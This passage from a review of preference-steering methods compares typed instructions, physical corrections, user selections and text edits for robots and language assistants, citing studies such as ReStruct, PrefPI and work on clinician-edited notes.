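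Their system, ReStruct, starts with a trained policy that has two layers. A state machine represents the phases of the task, such as reaching and grasping, and which phase can follow which. A controller then produces the movements for each phase. If someone types "pick the red cube first", a vision-language model checks whether the phases are detailed enough to express this. If they aren't, it splits "pick" into "pick red" and "pick blue". It then translates the preference into a logical formula:

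$$\Diamond(\text{pick red}\wedge\bigcirc\Diamond\,\text{pick blue})$$

The symbol $\Diamond$ means "at some point", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\bigcirc$ means "from the next step", so the formula requires the robot to pick up the red cube at some point and the blue one later. Software turns the formula into a second state machine that accepts only sequences satisfying it. Running the two machines together removes every route through the task that would break the preference. The system also replays earlier demonstrations, discards those that the combined machine rejects, and guides the unchanged controller with movements from the rest.

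On a real robot arm, ReStruct completed the task while satisfying the preference 92.5 per cent of the time on average. In one test, the preference concerned how close the arm came to a power strip while carrying a teapot. ReStruct succeeded in every trial, while a vision-language-action model given the preference in its prompt succeeded in 19 per cent. This is good evidence that a robot can follow a typed preference without retraining, and that adding the preference to a prompt often doesn't work.

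The tests concerned the order of steps, the colour of objects, or whether a path was near or far. These are all easy to say, so the results aren't evidence that words can convey fine preferences. The method also works only with behaviour in the demonstrations, or new combinations of it. To keep the teapot 30 centimetres from the power strip, the system would need suitable demonstrations and a way to tell 30 centimetres from 20.

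Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, steer a robot without any description of the preference. The robot attempts the task many times and the user picks out the attempts they like best. The system trains one version of the policy on these attempts and another on all successful attempts so far. It then combines the two in a way that exaggerates the difference between them, and the new policy makes the next batch of attempts. In an idealised version of the method, the new probability of a motion $\xi$ is

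$$p_{\text{new}}(\xi)\propto p_{\text{old}}(\xi)\,g(\xi)^w$$

where $g(\xi)$ is the chance that the user would select the motion and $w$ is the strength of the exaggeration. Suppose 10 per cent of a robot's motions are high and the rest are low, and the user selects 85 per cent of the high ones and 35 per cent of the low ones. With $w=1$, high motions become 21 per cent of the total. With $w=5$, the value used in the simulated tests with a vision-language-action model, they become 90 per cent.

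After three rounds of 50 attempts, a real robot arm lifted an object to 19.8 centimetres, up from 10.7. Nobody demonstrated the higher path or told the robot that height mattered. The result counts against the claim that steering always requires a semantic understanding of the preference. A user who can recognise a better motion but can't say why it is better could, in principle, steer a robot in the same way.

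However, the preferences in these tests were easy to name. In the simulated version of the height test, the researchers ranked successful attempts by the maximum height of a bowl, so the robot was learning "higher". The other preferences were for moving faster, further to one side or throwing further. More was always better, whereas a massage client wants a particular pressure and dislikes anything much above or below it. The theory allows for such preferences, because users could start choosing gentler attempts once the robot pressed too hard, but the steering tests didn't include one.

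The method also depends on how varied the robot's behaviour is at the start. When Rho and colleagues trained one policy on a wide range of heights and another on a narrow range, the first reached about 24 centimetres and still succeeded at its task more than 85 per cent of the time. The second reached about 20 centimetres and succeeded about half the time. Judging 150 attempts also takes much more work than pushing the robot once or saying "higher".

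The two systems suit different preferences. A rule about the order of steps is easy to type but would take many comparisons to teach, because the robot would have to infer that order was the reason for each choice. When a person can recognise the right amount but not name it, choosing between options is easier than typing an instruction.

### Where corrections do not reach

Even if words miss some preferences, corrections can't replace instructions, because a person can correct a robot only when they have a chance to intervene. Someone asleep can't correct a robot that cleans the kitchen at night, and no one can correct a throw that is over before they can react. Some mistakes, such as pouring bleach into the wrong container, may be too harmful to allow even once. An instruction can cover all these cases in advance.

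Previews in a simulator, like those that Jain and colleagues used, make corrections possible in more situations. But a simulator may leave out what matters, such as how a liquid splashes, and nobody will want to watch a preview of everything a household robot does.

General prohibitions and strict priorities are also hard to teach by pushing. In *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, Jia and How (2026) give the example of a delivery robot that should keep off lawns unless this would mean crossing a kerb it can't climb. Avoiding the kerb takes absolute priority, so the robot should never try to cross it, however much grass that would spare. The weighted sum that most robots learn from corrections can't guarantee this priority.

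Suppose the robot assigns a penalty of 10 to a kerb and 1 to each metre of lawn. It will correctly cross 5 metres of lawn to avoid a kerb, but if the lawn is 28 metres wide, it will try the kerb instead and get stuck. Raising the kerb's penalty to 30 fixes this case but fails on a 40-metre lawn. Someone who corrects the robot only on small lawns will never see the problem.

Jia and How enforce the order of priority directly. While the robot's policy is generating possible paths, their method changes each one to reduce the distance on grass, but adds a correction whenever this would make the path harder to travel. It then keeps the paths that are easiest to travel and chooses the ones with the least grass from these. In one example, the distance on grass fell from 28.3 metres to zero. The advantage was smaller in a manipulation benchmark where the costs varied less between attempts, and a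 well-chosen fixed weight did equally well there. Engineers also have to write a formula for each cost, so telling the robot "keep off the lawn" isn't enough. But the priority is simple to state, and no finite number of pushes could show that it has no exceptions.

Words can also give a reason, which matters most when the person is wrong. Suppose someone presses the coffee arm down without noticing a lit candle below it. The press alone doesn't show whether they have seen the candle. If the arm obeys, it may knock the candle over, and if it resists, the person will probably push harder. A robot that can talk could mention the candle, and the person could then let go or explain that they are about to move it. People can be wrong in words too, but someone who says "go lower, there's nothing there" at least reveals the mistake.

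### Editing a draft

People can correct a text assistant by editing its draft, much as they can correct a robot by pushing its arm. Either correction changes what the machine produced and shows what the person would rather have. An editor can change a sentence that sounds wrong without being able to say what is wrong with it. Telling an assistant what to write is therefore different from showing it the wording one wants, even though both use language.

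Misra and colleagues point out that one edit provides three kinds of evidence. The edited text is an example to copy, it is better than the draft, and the amount of editing is a measure of how bad the draft was. Their mathematical analysis assumes that people edit according to a rule much like the noisily rational model:

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}$$

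The left side compares how often a person given task $x$ would change text $y$ into $y'$ with how often they would do the reverse. The right side compares how often an ideal assistant would write each text. If someone would change "Best regards" to "Thanks" four times as often as the reverse, the ideal assistant writes "Thanks" four times as often as "Best regards".

One approach is to train several versions of an assistant on different kinds of evidence, then use whichever version's output needs the least editing while occasionally trying the others. In tests with simulated users, this worked better than relying on one kind of evidence.

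Other systems turn edits into words. *DoubleAgents* (2025) uses a language model to briefly describe each edit, for example that the user replaced "Best regards" with "Thanks" in a first email. *Promptile* (2026) stores reusable pieces of people's prompts. If a user repeatedly rewrites a suggested piece, the system saves the new version and offers it in similar situations. People can read and change written descriptions, but the descriptions may leave something out.

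Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, tried to make such descriptions more precise. Their method, PROSE, writes a text from its current description of a user's style, compares it with what the user wrote, and revises the description until the two texts match or it reaches a limit. It then removes anything from the description that the user's earlier writing doesn't support. PROSE scored 33 per cent higher than an earlier method that inferred a description in one step. Adding examples of the user's writing raised the gain to 47 per cent, so the examples seem to have conveyed something the descriptions missed.

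The users in these tests were language models, and their preferences were lists of phrases such as "use emojis". As in the robot studies, the researchers had put the preferences into words before the test began, so the tests can't show how much a description would leave out when a style has never been put into words.

Learning from real people's edits is harder than learning from simulated users' edits. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had people revise summaries of Wikipedia articles for either young children or busy managers. One system used the person's last five edits as examples, another kept a written list of inferred preferences, and a third didn't learn. With simulated users, both learning systems improved after a single edit. With 30 people, the system that used examples didn't improve significantly. The system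 that kept a list did (p = 0.003), but only eight people used it, and all of them seemed to be only cutting sentences. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither system provided a real benefit.

One failure in their study closely matches the argument about fine preferences. The system correctly noted that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but it didn't record the lengths, which the edit showed, and its later summaries were no shorter. This is a weakness of the description more than of language, since the system could have counted the words. It also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a current model might do better. But a system that can't identify which amounts matter may still fail to count them.

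People also tended to make the smallest change they could accept, like the tired person who stops pressing when the mug is low enough. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues criticise learning from edits partly because the assistant's draft influences what the person ends up writing. In their own tests, the user and the assistant write separately. This gives cleaner evidence of the user's style, but a real user would have to do the work they wanted the assistant to do.

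The comparison between edits and pushes is weakest when an edit adds information. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied notes that an AI system had drafted from conversations between clinicians and patients. They estimate that more than 45 per cent of the edited notes in a collection of 30,000 encounters contained at least one change that the system's input didn't support. For example, a doctor may have added a test result that nobody mentioned aloud. A model trained to imitate such edits may learn to invent test results.

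The researchers tested this with hospital summaries. Because real edited notes are private, they had a language model revise AI drafts to match summaries that clinicians had written. Training on these edits made three models include more of what clinicians considered important, but also more unsupported statements. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When the researchers removed the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement and stayed about as accurate as before. Nurse practitioners who reviewed ten cases judged the original model's summaries better supported than those of the model trained on all the edits in eight. They judged the model trained without the unsupported edits at least as good as the original in nine.

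A person who pushes a robot may also be acting on information the robot lacks, such as that a handle is hot. A robot that copies the push without that information may take a needless detour, whereas a text model that copies an edit in the same way may state something false about a patient.

Edits are also a poorer guide to effort than physical corrections. A robot can measure how hard someone pushes, but Misra and colleagues measure the effort of an edit by how many pieces of text it changes. Deleting a long paragraph in a second therefore counts as a larger edit than replacing one word, even though finding the better word may take a minute.

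A push usually teaches only the robot being pushed, while a company may train one model on edits from thousands of people and must then separate personal taste from general improvements. When Jeong and colleagues asked a language model to do this, it agreed with experts on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on only 16. The strictest version of their filter removes edits that it labels as personal, such as changes from paragraphs to bullet points. This makes sense for a model that many clinicians share, but it discards the edits most useful for learning how a particular clinician likes to write.
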